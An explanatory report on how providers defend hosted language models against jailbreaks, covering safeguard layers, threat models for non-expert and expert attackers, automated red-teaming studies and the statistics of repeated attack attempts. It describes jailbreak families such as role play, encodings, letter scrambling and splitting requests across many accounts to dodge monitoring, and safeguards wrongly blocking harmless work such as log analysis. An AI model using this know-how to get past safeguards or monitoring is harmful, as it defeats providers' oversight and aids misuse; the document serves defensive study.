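# Defending hosted language models against non-expert and expert attackers

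## Hosted language models and the safeguards around them

A large language model is a computer program that writes text, including computer code, in reply to written requests. Its abilities depend on its weights, a very large set of numbers set during training. Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights are published so that anyone with suitable hardware can run and alter a copy. Other developers keep the weights on their own servers and let customers send requests over the internet, through an app or a programming interface (API) that connects the model to the customer's own software. These are called hosted models, and they include the models behind ChatGPT and Claude.

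Most customers want help with ordinary work, but a few want help that the provider prohibits, and in some fields models can now give useful help of that kind. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, found that non-experts who used a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol for recovering a virus, compared with a group that had only the internet. Providers therefore use safeguards, which are any measures that keep a model from giving prohibited help, such as training it to refuse or banning accounts.

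### What hosting allows

Every request to a hosted model and every answer passes through the provider's machines. The provider can read and record this traffic. It can also change a safeguard for all customers overnight and close the account of anyone who abuses the service.

A developer that has published a model's weights cannot apply these safeguards to the copies. The UK AI Security Institute explains that cheap, basic techniques remove the refusals trained into an open-weight model, and that whoever runs a copy can disable any monitoring that came with it. If someone discovers a weakness later, the developer cannot fix the copies already in circulation. *Beyond Release* (2025), a study of how developers give access to AI systems, lists the inability to monitor downloaded weights and the weaker control over access among the reasons for keeping parts of a system closed.

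A company that hosts its own model can suspend it or change its safeguards after release, as the AI company Anthropic did with Claude Fable 5 in 2026. Anthropic released the model on 9 June. Three days later the US government placed export controls on it, after learning that researchers at Amazon had bypassed its safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order required the company to bar foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone. It then trained a new classifier, a separate model that reads requests or answers and flags or blocks prohibited ones. The company says this classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Fable 5 came back on 1 July, and requests that the safeguards block now go to an older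 and less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. Customers did not have to install anything. If Anthropic had published the weights on 9 June, people could still run the copies they downloaded in those three days, unchanged.

The episode also showed that Anthropic could not tell which accounts belonged to foreigners, even though it controlled all of them.

Hosting a model protects it less when the provider gives customers more access to the system. Some providers let customers fine-tune a hosted model by training it further on their own examples. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, warns that a few dozen harmful examples can sometimes undo a model's training to refuse harmful requests. The provider can screen those examples before training starts, but it could not do so if customers were training a downloaded copy.

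### The path of a request

Suppose someone asks a hosted model to write ransomware, software that encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment for unlocking them. Providers arrange their safeguards differently, and few publish the details, but a well-defended system has roughly the following ones.

The would-be extortionist first needs an account. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) mentions defences against fraudulent account creation but does not describe them. A provider can also verify who its users are and give them different levels of access. In an example from the Frontier Model Forum, a developer verifies medical researchers and gives them a model with fewer restrictions on discussing pathogen characteristics, because they need it for work on vaccines. The extortionist has not been verified for such access and signs up for an ordinary account.

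An input classifier then checks the request. The simplest kind is a general language model instructed to judge whether a text is harmful. A provider can also train a classifier specifically for this task, as a later section explains. Either kind can produce a score, and the provider sets the threshold above which the system intervenes. The system would probably stop a plain request for ransomware at this point, but the classifier may let the request through if the person disguises it as routine office programming.

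The next safeguard is the model itself. During training, developers show it examples of requests it should decline and reward it for declining, so it often refuses on its own. According to the Frontier Model Forum, this training changes the model's surface behaviour but leaves the underlying capability in place. A model that declines to write ransomware may still be able to write it, and may do so if the request is reworded.

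If the model begins to answer, an output classifier checks the text as it is generated and can stop it partway. This helps against disguised requests, because code that encrypts someone's files and leaves a ransom note is recognisable however the request was disguised. Instead of blocking outright, the system can alter the answer or end the session. When Anthropic detects a possible attempt to produce spam or malware, it can also add to the model's standing instructions to steer the reply away from harm.

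The last layer works after the conversation is over, when providers search their logs for patterns that are not visible in any single exchange. For potentially harmful cyber use, Anthropic summarises individual interactions and then analyses the summaries for signs of misuse across an account. This might expose a person who asked for ransomware in twenty innocent-looking pieces. Human reviewers can examine the doubtful cases. For now they judge ambiguous material better than software does, but they are slow, and customers have reason to dislike strangers reading their conversations. The provider can then warn the user or close the account and, in severe cases, alert the police. These measures come too late to prevent the first harmful answer, but they can stop the attacker from getting more.

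### Jailbreaks, success rates and false positives

Four terms recur throughout the field. A harmless example can illustrate them: a newspaper website hosts a model whose only rule is not to give away the day's crossword answers.

A **jailbreak** is a way of prompting or using a model that gets past its safeguards. For example, a reader might pass the clue for 7 across off as homework and get an answer the model is supposed to withhold.

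A **universal jailbreak** is one reusable technique that works on most harmful requests in a domain. The homework story would qualify if it produced the answer to nearly every clue. Testers use different thresholds. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) counts a technique as universal if it succeeds on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one domain. The UK AI Security Institute requires that it reliably extract prohibited information, with accuracy close to that of a similarly capable model without safeguards. Breadth matters because serious harm tends to take many steps. Anthropic points out in a draft scheme for grading jailbreaks that a broad technique is more likely to cover all of those steps, whereas a narrow one may help the attacker with only some of them.

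The **attack success rate** is the share of attack attempts that obtain the prohibited help. If the reader tries the homework story on twenty clues and gets five answers, the rate is 25%. Published rates are easy to misread because some testers count each attempt separately, while others count an attack as successful on a request if any of several attempts works. If an attack works 40% of the time and each try is independent, the chance that at least one of five tries succeeds is 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92%. One table can therefore report 40% and another 92% for the same attack on the same model.

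A **false positive** is a harmless request that a safeguard blocks or flags, as when a reader asks the crossword model what an anagram is and it refuses to answer. False positives can hinder important work. OpenMined's *Hugging Face had to leave the commercial APIs* describes a break-in at Hugging Face, which distributes AI models. Its security team gave the attack logs to hosted models for analysis, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs contained malicious commands. The team instead investigated the intrusion with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai.

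Providers deliberately accept some false positives. Anthropic sets its cyber classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin, so that fewer harmful ones get through. It made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The company acknowledges that the classifier it added in June flags even more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

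### Which harms the strongest safeguards target

Providers reserve their strongest safeguards for a short list of catastrophic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and serious cyberattacks, such as those on critical infrastructure. The list comes from large developers' published safety frameworks, which specify the capabilities that would require a developer to add safeguards before going further. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), every member firm has a framework that names advanced cyber threats as a key risk. Timm and colleagues identify biological weapons and offensive hacking as the areas on the list where developers have spent the most effort.

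Providers' ordinary content rules also forbid many other things, including fraud and spam, but providers enforce these rules less strictly, partly because the harms are smaller. A provider can justify refusing many innocent questions if doing so might prevent an epidemic, but it would struggle to justify annoying customers as much to stop some junk mail. Another reason is that each additional check adds computing work, and classifiers at Anthropic have to process trillions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write).

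The other part of the reason is that harmful and harmless uses overlap more in some categories than in others. The UK AI Security Institute observes that a category with few harmless uses may be easier to defend without disrupting legitimate use. Very few people need to know how to make a pathogen more dangerous, but scammers and charities both want persuasive letters, and it is often impossible to tell from the text alone which of them is asking.

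Computer security is an awkward case, because the harm can be very great and the overlap is very large too. Anthropic deals with this by sorting requests to Fable 5 into four groups:

| Group | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (authorised break-in attempts), writing code that exploits a vulnerability | Block, until the company can better restrict access to known good actors |
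| Low-risk dual use | Finding vulnerabilities that other models or tools can already find | Allow many, block a large fraction as safety margin |
| Benign use | Debugging, log analysis, installing security patches | Allow |

These classifiers do not cover cheating at video games, automated copying of websites, or fraud that involves no malware. The company has separate classifiers for some such activities and does not consider others harmful.

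The same model can be hard to misuse for one purpose and easy to misuse for another. The UK AI Security Institute found that jailbreaks were much easier to obtain for other kinds of misuse than for biological misuse. It also found that, even within a category, some malicious requests got an answer without a jailbreak. A news story about a chatbot that wrote a scam email is therefore weak evidence of how well the same chatbot is defended against misuse for biological weapons.

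### The starting point in May 2024

Until recently, none of these safeguards held up well even against simple attacks. The clearest record comes from the UK AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute. It ran a first round of tests on publicly available models in April 2024, as its *Fourth progress report* notes, and published the results in May. *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI* describes how the team tested the safeguards of four unnamed models, using harmful questions from a public collection and from a private set of its own.

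The team first asked the models the questions directly. Most of the models refused most of the time, though one complied with up to 28% of the private questions. The team then built one basic attack for each model, which either placed the question in a fixed template or reworded it in a few steps that a computer could carry out. They tuned each attack on a small set of questions and tested it on others they had held back, so the result could not come from fitting the wording to particular questions. They scored both the first answer and the most compliant of five.

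With five attempts at each question, every model complied at least once on 90 to 100% of the questions, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Chatbots Highly Vulnerable to Jailbreaks, UK Researchers Find*. The researchers also checked whether the attacks made the models less accurate, since a garbled answer does little harm. They saw no substantial drop in accuracy on harmless questions about similar subjects, which suggests but does not prove that the harmful answers were correct too.

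These figures count the best of five attempts by researchers who had built the attacks themselves. The institute left for later work both the likelihood that an ordinary user would find such an attack and the layers of safeguards beyond the model's own refusals. Even so, a single simple technique per model got answers to nearly everything the testers asked about. That is no longer true of the best-defended systems. In July 2026, Timm and colleagues ran combinations of common techniques against Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found no universal jailbreak in either. However, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) caution in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that researchers still consistently find ways around developers' safeguards.

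## Deciding which attackers to defend against

A provider that tried to stop every conceivable misuser would have to refuse so many requests that few customers would stay. It therefore has to choose which attackers its safeguards must stop, and record that choice in what security engineers call a threat model. The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to describe the attackers' skills, tools and resources in the threat model, and to list the steps from the first request to the eventual damage. Developers can then identify the steps where most attackers would fail without help, and concentrate on withholding help with those steps.

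A provider needs a threat model to judge whether a safeguard works. If an expert needs two weeks to find a jailbreak, the safeguard is inadequate for a provider that promised to stop experts, but it may be good enough if the provider only promised to stop people who copy tricks from the internet. A **non-expert attacker** tries direct requests and published techniques, has little time or money, and cannot develop new techniques. An **expert attacker** studies a particular system and develops or adapts techniques against it over hours or weeks.

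### Two kinds of expertise

Both definitions concern **jailbreak expertise**, which is skill at getting past safeguards. **Domain expertise** is skill in what the harmful task requires, such as biology or breaking into computer networks. A virology professor who has never tried to jailbreak a chatbot is a non-expert attacker, while a teenager who does it every weekend may be an expert. Anthropic's draft scheme for grading jailbreaks scores the two skills separately.

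An attacker who is not an expert in either weapons or jailbreaking would need a lot of help from the model. According to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), a non-expert who wanted to build a CBRN weapon would probably need dozens of answers over weeks or months. He would not know what to ask at the start, and he would need help to find out why a step had failed. Refusal training and classifiers can often stop him because he asks plainly or pastes in a technique from a forum. His long dependence on the model also gives the provider many chances to notice him. If a safeguard flagged each request independently with a probability of only one in five, the chance that thirty requests would all pass unflagged would be 0.8³⁰, or about 0.1%. This calculation does not hold for a universal jailbreak, because a technique that gets one request through will probably get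 the rest through too.

A person with only jailbreak expertise wants the same tutoring and is more likely to get it, but can't tell good answers from bad ones, and jailbroken answers are often worse. When Anthropic invited the public to attack an earlier version of its classifiers, the answers people extracted usually lacked details that an unguarded model supplied, though partly because contestants stopped improving an answer once it passed. An amateur might not notice gaps that a chemist would. This is less of a handicap in hacking, since anyone can run a program and see whether it works. Safeguards probably won't keep this person out forever, but they can make him search for a long time and lose accounts along the way. A provider can also offer to pay him for reporting what he finds. In 2025 Anthropic was paying between $1,500 and $26,000 for a universal CBRN jailbreak.

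An attacker whose only expertise is in the subject itself is harder to recognise. A trained microbiologist might need just one missing detail, and an afternoon with the model could be enough to get it. She already writes like a professional, so a classifier strict enough to block her would also block her honest colleagues. Anthropic concedes that its protection is weaker where a small amount of guidance is enough to do harm. A provider can still block a few narrow subjects for nearly everyone and verify the identity of those who need them, but a malicious specialist may have valid credentials.

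An attacker with both skills, such as a professional intrusion group with a member who studies language models, mostly wants the model for speed and scale. The group can already do much of the work itself, so a refusal does little more than delay it. No safeguard on individual requests is likely to stop such attackers indefinitely. The provider can slow them down, close their accounts when it finds them, and restrict its most capable model to customers it has checked.

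### Time, money, accounts and access

A threat model needs to specify how much time an attacker has as well as how skilled they are, because the same person is more dangerous with a month than with an evening. In Anthropic's public challenge, the four contestants who obtained answers to all eight test questions spent an estimated 50 hours each on average, and none spent fewer than 33. Someone with only a weekend would probably have run out of time.

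An attacker with money can pay someone else to find a jailbreak. Anthropic calculates that its top reward pays a skilled person about $520 an hour for a jailbreak that takes 50 hours. A criminal who offered more might get the technique instead, so the company watches for black markets in jailbreaks and compares their value with its own rewards.

The number of accounts an attacker has limits how much he can experiment. If a provider closes an account after a few suspicious requests, an attacker with one account learns very little before losing it, while an attacker with two hundred can lose several a day and keep learning. The second attacker can also divide a project among his accounts so that none contains more than a fragment of it.

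The kind of access matters at least as much. A chat app user types requests by hand, under standing instructions the provider has written. An API customer can write those instructions and have a program send thousands of requests. Agent tools let the model act, such as by running commands or opening web pages. An attacker can then have the model carry out part of an intrusion instead of describing one. The provider then has to judge a series of commands that may each look ordinary.

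Fine-tuning helps an attacker even more because it can undo a model's refusals. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) warns in a footnote that a system may be unable to pass its attack tests if untrusted users get unmoderated fine-tuning. A provider that keeps separate classifiers around the altered model still has some defence, but test results from the ordinary chat app no longer describe the system under attack. Anthropic commits to reassessing its safeguards before offering fine-tuning or any comparably new form of access.

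Some customers also have fewer restrictions. Anthropic exempts vetted organisations from certain classifiers if their work requires it. Someone who steals such an organisation's API key, the secret code that identifies it to the provider, may not need a jailbreak.

### How novices obtain expert techniques

An expert may spend fifty hours on a jailbreak and then post it online, where anyone can copy it in a minute. Anthropic regards copying a published jailbreak as the most likely way for someone to get sustained help with a CBRN weapon. In 2025, it noted that such jailbreaks were widely available for most models without dedicated classifiers.

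Jailbreaking techniques also spread through training and public posts. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking so that they can troubleshoot weapons and plan attacks. One capable instructor in such a group could teach techniques to many people who would never have found them on their own. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also observe that many jailbreakers publish their findings on X because the official reward programmes would require them to stay silent indefinitely.

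Copying a jailbreak takes some work. In Anthropic's public challenge, even contestants who had answers to seven of the eight questions needed at least three more hours for the last one. On the sixth question, they needed at least 40 rounds of feedback from a grader, which a novice at home does not have. However, this evidence comes from one contest, and the contestants had no reason to make their methods easy for others to use. Someone who wanted to sell a jailbreak or teach it to a group would try harder to do so.

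A provider that worries only about novices still has to find out what experts can do. It also has to measure how long each published technique keeps working, since novices can use it until it stops working.

### Automated attackers

A novice can also use another language model to carry out the attack. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) measured how well this works in more than 600 pairings of attacker and target models. The attackers were 22 open-weight models of varying ability, each trained on about 1,500 harmful examples so that it would no longer refuse to help with an attack. The 29 targets included closed models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

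In each trial, the attacking model received one of 50 harmful tasks from HarmBench, a public test collection. It wrote messages meant to make the target comply and improved them using the target's replies and a judging model's score, for up to 25 attempts. A task counted as a success if any attempt worked. The researchers ran four published procedures of this type and kept the best result for each pair of attacker and target. They compared the models' general ability using scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects.

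Better models made better attackers. Averaged over the targets, success rose almost in a straight line with the attacker's exam score. Against a given target, what counted was the gap between the two models. If *a* is the attacker's score and *t* the target's, both written as fractions, the researchers define the gap as

δ = ln(*a* / (1 − *a*)) − ln(*t* / (1 − *t*)).

Their median line across the targets then predicts the attack success rate *p*:

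ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = 1.73δ − 0.79.

An attacker that scores 80% on the exam, facing a target that scores 60%, has a gap of about 0.98 and a predicted success rate of 71%. The predicted rate is 31% when the two models score the same, and 8% when the attacker scores 60% and the target scores 80%.

Four early Llama models from Meta resisted attack much better than their exam scores would suggest, and the researchers left them out of the median line. They suspect Meta's safety training was responsible, although some of these models also refused harmless requests. Later Llama models returned to the general trend. A provider that makes the effort can therefore do better than the trend.

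Panfilov and colleagues also use the curve to forecast that human attackers will become less effective as models outscore them, which is much more speculative. They represent a human by an exam score of 89.8%, which is a poor measure of talent for deception, and the four procedures cover only part of what people try. As the researchers acknowledge, a person who finds a trick on one task reuses it on the next. The target models also relied mainly on their own refusals, so the figures may not apply to a system with strong classifiers around the model.

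Another result suggests that automation does not fully replace domain expertise, because an amateur with 25 answers still has to know which one to use. The quality of the judging model made almost no difference to the success rate when all 25 attempts counted, but better judges raised the rate when only their top-ranked attempt counted.

The researchers recommend retesting deployed systems whenever a substantially stronger open-weight model appears. This advice holds even if the forecast is wrong, because the release of a better model that anyone can download can make a hosted system easier to attack without any change by its provider.

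### Turning to another model

An attacker refused by one provider can go to another, and models differ widely in how much effort they take to jailbreak. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that combinations of simple public techniques produced tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models. A non-expert doesn't have to defeat the best-defended model if another meets their needs.

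The strongest safeguards mainly deny an attacker abilities that the guarded model has and the best model he can use freely lacks. If the two models are about equally good at the harmful task, a refusal is mostly an inconvenience. An attacker may also combine them, using a weakly defended model for the openly harmful steps and sending the more capable one only questions that look innocent.

Developers therefore have to say what they are comparing their model with, and the choice changes what counts as harm. For its CBRN safeguards in 2025, Anthropic counted harm beyond what attackers could have done with the tools of 2023. For computer vulnerabilities, it compares Fable 5 with other models widely available now. A fixed date keeps the standard from loosening when a competitor releases a badly defended model. But as time passes, it obliges the provider to withhold help that people can easily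 get elsewhere, which inconveniences honest customers and does little to hinder attackers.

### Whom developers say they cover

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with protections it calls AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. Its policy requires them for models that could significantly help people with a basic scientific education, such as an undergraduate degree, to obtain, produce or deploy CBRN weapons. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 was such a model, but applied the protections as a precaution.

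This threshold specifies the attacker's domain expertise but not their skill at jailbreaking. Anthropic addressed that separately: its main concern was an attacker using a universal jailbreak that gives detailed, accurate answers and can be found with an ordinary web search. It expected such jailbreaks to be available on at most one day in every five to ten.

It considered other routes and judged them unlikely. The attacker might discover a jailbreak himself, buy one, misuse a trusted customer's exemption, obtain stolen weights, or ask a series of questions that look harmless. To buy a jailbreak, he would need a seller who had found the technique well before the people who report jailbreaks for rewards or post them publicly, and who sold it only to buyers who kept quiet. Judging this unlikely assumes that enough skilled people take part in the reward programme. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect,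 based on reactions to a similar programme at OpenAI, that some skilled people may already be staying away from that one because of its confidentiality terms.

According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections*, these measures are not meant to address misuse unrelated to CBRN weapons, non-universal jailbreaks, or single facts that are already easy to find, such as the formula of a well-known nerve agent. At first the classifiers covered only biological weapons. Anthropic's main analysis also provisionally excluded attackers who need only brief help, though the company said it was unsure how likely they were. Anthropic has since built the cyber classifiers for Fable 5, and a later Anthropic risk report treats the production of novel chemical and biological weapons as a separate threat model.

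Anthropic's ASL-3 standard does not cover the theft of model weights by state programmes that specifically target the company. This exclusion leaves open whether the safeguards against jailbreaks should stop a government's agents who simply open an account.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bases its scope on what a model can do. It separates Tracked Categories of capability from Research Categories, which could also lead to severe harm but do not yet meet OpenAI's criteria for tracking. Computer security is a Tracked Category, and in September 2026 OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra had reached the Critical level in that category. At that level, a model with the right tools and access can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. A customer of such a model needs much less domain expertise,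 because the model supplies it. The definition of the Critical level does not specify how skilled a jailbreaker the safeguards must withstand. The framework may soon change, since OpenAI was rewriting it in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

Other developers differ in how precisely they describe an attacker. In the Frontier Model Forum's comparison of cyber thresholds, Amazon specifies a "moderately skilled actor" with an undergraduate's knowledge of offensive computer security, while Meta describes only outcomes, such as an automated break-in to a well-protected corporate network. The Forum finds that the frameworks concentrate on low-skilled attackers and generally set no thresholds for highly skilled, well-resourced groups, although these could do the greatest harm. It suggests that such groups may gain less from the tools and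 pay more attention to international norms.

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) describes cyber operations that the company disrupted over six months. The people using Claude in them included suspected state-sponsored groups as well as criminals and politically motivated individuals. A threat model for computer security that considers only novices would leave out some of the people Anthropic has caught.

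### A requirement for an imagined product

Anthropic's ASL-3 standard requires tests showing that attackers "with realistic access levels and resources" are highly unlikely to get dangerous help consistently. As Anthropic acknowledges, the standard does not specify the number of hours, the level of access or the pass mark. An outsider needs those details to judge whether a provider has met its own standard.

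For example, a company might sell a hosted research assistant to biology students and small laboratories. Customers use it through a chat app or an API, and it can search the scientific literature and run code to analyse data. The company does not offer fine-tuning. Its requirement might read as follows, with invented numbers.

| | Non-expert attacker | Expert attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Skills | Has a biology degree and copies published jailbreaks | Develops new jailbreaks but has no training in biology |
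| Resources | Three months of evenings, $500, three accounts, and an open-weight model to rewrite requests | 100 hours, $20,000, twenty accounts, and the same open-weight model |
| Access | Chat app and API, with no special exemption | The same |
| Harm to prevent | Detailed, correct help with most steps of making and spreading a dangerous pathogen, beyond what free tools offer | The same help, or a technique that novices can copy |
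| Tolerated failure | Isolated answers, and a public universal jailbreak that works on at most 36 days a year and never for more than three days running | A universal jailbreak that takes at least 40 hours to find, if the company detects it within a day and stops it within three |

The limit of 36 days a year, or about one day in ten, allows for a new public jailbreak every month if each one works for three days. It also allows for a single jailbreak that works for five weeks if no others appear, but in that time a novice could get help, try something in the laboratory, fail and come back for advice. The limit of three consecutive days rules that out. This second limit is less useful against someone who prepares all their questions in advance, so it depends on the assumption that a novice needs advice after each failure.

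The company also has to write down which attackers the requirement does not cover. This one excludes a trained virologist who needs two or three details and a state laboratory with its own specialists. If the company thinks either is likely to become a customer, it has to verify users or withhold the most dangerous capabilities, because its ordinary safeguards are not required to stop them. If it later decides to sell fine-tuning, it has to rewrite the requirement before any customer uploads training examples.

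## Why safeguards stop most attacks and can still be bypassed

Developers train most safeguards on examples, so the safeguards work best on requests that resemble those examples. Safeguards usually stop a non-expert's plain questions and copied tricks, which tend to be similar to the training examples.

An expert looks for requests that do not resemble the examples the developer has collected. Some always remain because there are so many possible messages. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ different 100-token messages. Nearly all of them are gibberish, but the meaningful ones still far outnumber what a developer could collect. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the UK AI Security Institute's testing, Davies reported that his team had jailbroken every model it had tested, although some took far longer than others.

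A safeguard can have good **average-case robustness** but poor **worst-case robustness**. The first is how well it withstands a typical sample of attempts, and the second is how well it withstands the most effective attempt an attacker could find. A provider that blocks 999 of every 1,000 harmful requests has good average-case robustness, but its worst-case robustness is poor if the remaining request contains a technique that works on every subject.

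### Two causes proposed in 2023

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposes two reasons why refusal training fails. One is **competing objectives**. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. These aims rarely conflict in ordinary use, but an attacker can write a request that the model can refuse only by disobeying an instruction or writing something implausible. The newspaper's crossword model would face this conflict if a reader told it to play a tutor who never withholds an answer.

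The other cause is **mismatched generalisation**. A model learns its general abilities from a huge, varied body of text, but developers train its refusals on a much narrower set of examples, so it can have abilities that the refusal training never covered. If all the refusal examples for the crossword model were in English, it might decline to reveal 7 across in English but reveal it in Welsh.

To test these ideas, Wei and his co-authors tried 30 methods, most of them based on the two causes, on GPT-4, Claude v1.3 and GPT-3.5 Turbo. They used 32 harmful requests from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own safety testing. When asked directly, GPT-4 answered 3% of the requests and Claude answered none. The best combinations of simple techniques got GPT-4 to answer 94% and Claude to answer 84%. For every request, at least one method worked on each model. On 317 new requests, at least one of the three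 best methods worked for 96% with GPT-4 and 99% with Claude.

Control experiments supported the first cause. Replacing the crucial wording of one attack with something neutral cut its successes on GPT-4 from seven of the 32 requests to two, and reversing the instructions in another cut its successes from eight to none. The evidence is still indirect, because the researchers could not see how the companies had trained the models. They also counted any answer that addressed the request as a success, without checking its accuracy.

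Claude refused every attack that relied on role play, including one that worked on 75% of the requests with GPT-4. The researchers found signs that Anthropic had trained it specifically against harmful role play. These refusals would have stopped a novice who copied a role-play prompt from the internet, but they did not stop someone willing to try a different kind of attack.

A more capable model can also be vulnerable to attacks that fail on a weaker one. GPT-3.5 Turbo usually could not understand requests written in a common text encoding, but GPT-4 could, and it sometimes answered harmful ones. Wei and colleagues therefore argue that safeguards need to be about as sophisticated as the model they protect. A filter that cannot read an encoding cannot recognise a harmful request written in it.

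*A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) classifies weaknesses by which domains of language a model's training covered. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) hypothesises that a model can resist several attack techniques separately and still fail when they are combined, because its safety training did not cover the combination. *Stop Testing Attacks, Start Diagnosing Defenses* (Dhahbi and Thimmaraju, 2026) reports 3,312 single-message tests on GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, in which the defences were strongest against telltale wording and weaker at recognising intent.

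In a public competition that Davies describes, more capable models tended to be harder to jailbreak, but only slightly. Some researchers had hoped that smarter models would understand when someone was trying to misuse them, but Davies attributes the large improvements to targeted work by companies, such as adding classifiers or training specifically for robustness.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

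Models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same request can get a refusal once and an answer the next time. Let *p* be the probability that a single attempt succeeds. If *p* stays the same and the attempts are independent, the earlier calculation for five tries extends to any number *n*, and the probability of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

Suppose *p*, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is 0.1%. Someone who tries 20 times in an evening has about a 2% chance of success. A program that tries 1,000 times has a 63% chance, and one that tries 3,000 times has a 95% chance. To limit a program to a 2% chance over 1,000 tries, the provider would have to reduce *p* to about 0.002%.

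Errors in grading accumulate in the same way. If a grading program wrongly counts 0.5% of refusals as harmful answers, it will almost certainly report at least one success in 1,000 refusals. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) sent unchanged requests repeatedly and found an apparent success rate of 100% when it checked only for typical refusal phrases, 50% when a language model graded the answers, and about 42% in an informal manual review. Even at 42%, a single refusal is weak evidence that the model will keep refusing when the request is repeated.

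### When the formula fails

The formula overestimates the share of requests that get answered when some requests never succeed. Suppose half of a set of harmful requests each have a 1% chance of being answered on each try, and a classifier always blocks the other half. The average chance is 0.5%. With that average, the formula predicts that 1,000 tries will get answers to 99% of the requests, but the true figure cannot exceed 50%.

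Real requests vary in this way, though less starkly. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, reanalysed repeated attacks on several leading models, which used 159 requests from the HarmBench collection. For any one request, the chance that every attempt failed shrank as quickly as the formula predicts. The average over all the requests rose more slowly. For most models it roughly followed

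−ln(*S*) = *a* × *k*⁻ᵇ,

where *S* is the average success rate after *k* attempts, and *a* and *b* are constants for the model and type of attack. If *b* is 0.3, ten times as many attempts only halve the left-hand side. Easy requests succeed early, and the rest of the attempts go into a few that almost never do. Llama 3 8B was an exception. Its success rate rose faster because every request succeeded within the number of attempts allowed, so there were no stubborn ones to slow the average.

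Testers can use this variation to predict what a patient attacker will achieve. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, ran three automated attacks on Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4.1-mini. After 1,000 attempts per request, the attacks had succeeded on between 72% and 100% of the requests, depending on the attack, model and grader. The researchers tried to predict these results from only 100 attempts, using the formula

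*S*(*N*) = 1 − (1 − *S*(*n*)) × (*n* / *N*)^α.

Here *S*(*n*) is the measured success rate after *n* attempts, and *S*(*N*) is the predicted rate after a larger number *N*. The exponent α is estimated from how the probability of success per attempt varies between requests, and it is lower when more requests have a very low probability. If 100 attempts succeed on 70% of the requests and α is 0.4, the formula predicts 88% after 1,000 attempts.

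These predictions were wrong by an average of 1.7 percentage points. A simpler method, which applies 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ to each request using its observed success rate, was wrong by 12 points and never overestimated the success rate. A request with a true success rate of 0.1% has a 90% chance of producing no successes in 100 attempts. The simpler method would then predict a zero chance of success, though the request would probably succeed within 1,000 attempts.

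The number of attempts can change which attack is most dangerous. Against GPT-4.1-mini, random changes to the letters and capitals in a request worked less often on the first try than attacks written by a specially trained model. By the fifteenth try, the random changes worked more often, and after 1,000 tries they had succeeded on 93% of requests, compared with 75% for the trained model's attacks. Feng and colleagues tested only two fairly small models, so these percentages do not describe the best-defended systems. Their forecasts also apply only to requests like those they tested. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that success follows a clean power law and attributes part of the curve's shape to the limited size of the test collections.

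The basic formula underestimates the chance of success when an attacker learns from failure. Suppose an attacker's chance of success per attempt, *p*, starts at 0.1% and doubles after every 100 attempts. After 400 attempts, she has a 78% chance of having succeeded at least once, compared with 33% if she had learned nothing.

### Two systems with a 4% success rate

Suppose testers send 1,000 different harmful requests to each of two systems, once each, and both systems answer 40. In the first system, every request has a 4% chance of getting an answer each time it is sent. In the second, 40 of the requests always get an answer and the other 960 never do. The test results are the same, but an attacker who keeps resending a refused request can eventually get an answer only from the first system.

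*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) defines several measures that help separate such cases. The table shows three of them, along with the average and the effect of repeating each request.

| Measure | 4% chance on every request | Certain success on 4% of requests |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 4% | 4% |
| Aggregate risk: chance of at least one answer from 25 random requests, sent once each | About 64% | About 64% |
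| Share of requests answered at least once in ten tries | 34% | 4% |
| Behaviour frequency: share of requests that succeed more than half the time | 0% | 4% |
| Worst-query risk: highest success probability of any request | 4% | 100% |

An attacker with 30 questions would need about 25 tries for each one on the first system, or 750 in total, and the safeguards would block about 720 of them. He would also learn little from his successes, since wording that worked once has only a 4% chance of working again. Real attacks that depend on luck have a milder version of this problem. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024), text prompts that had worked once worked only about 30% of the time when resent.

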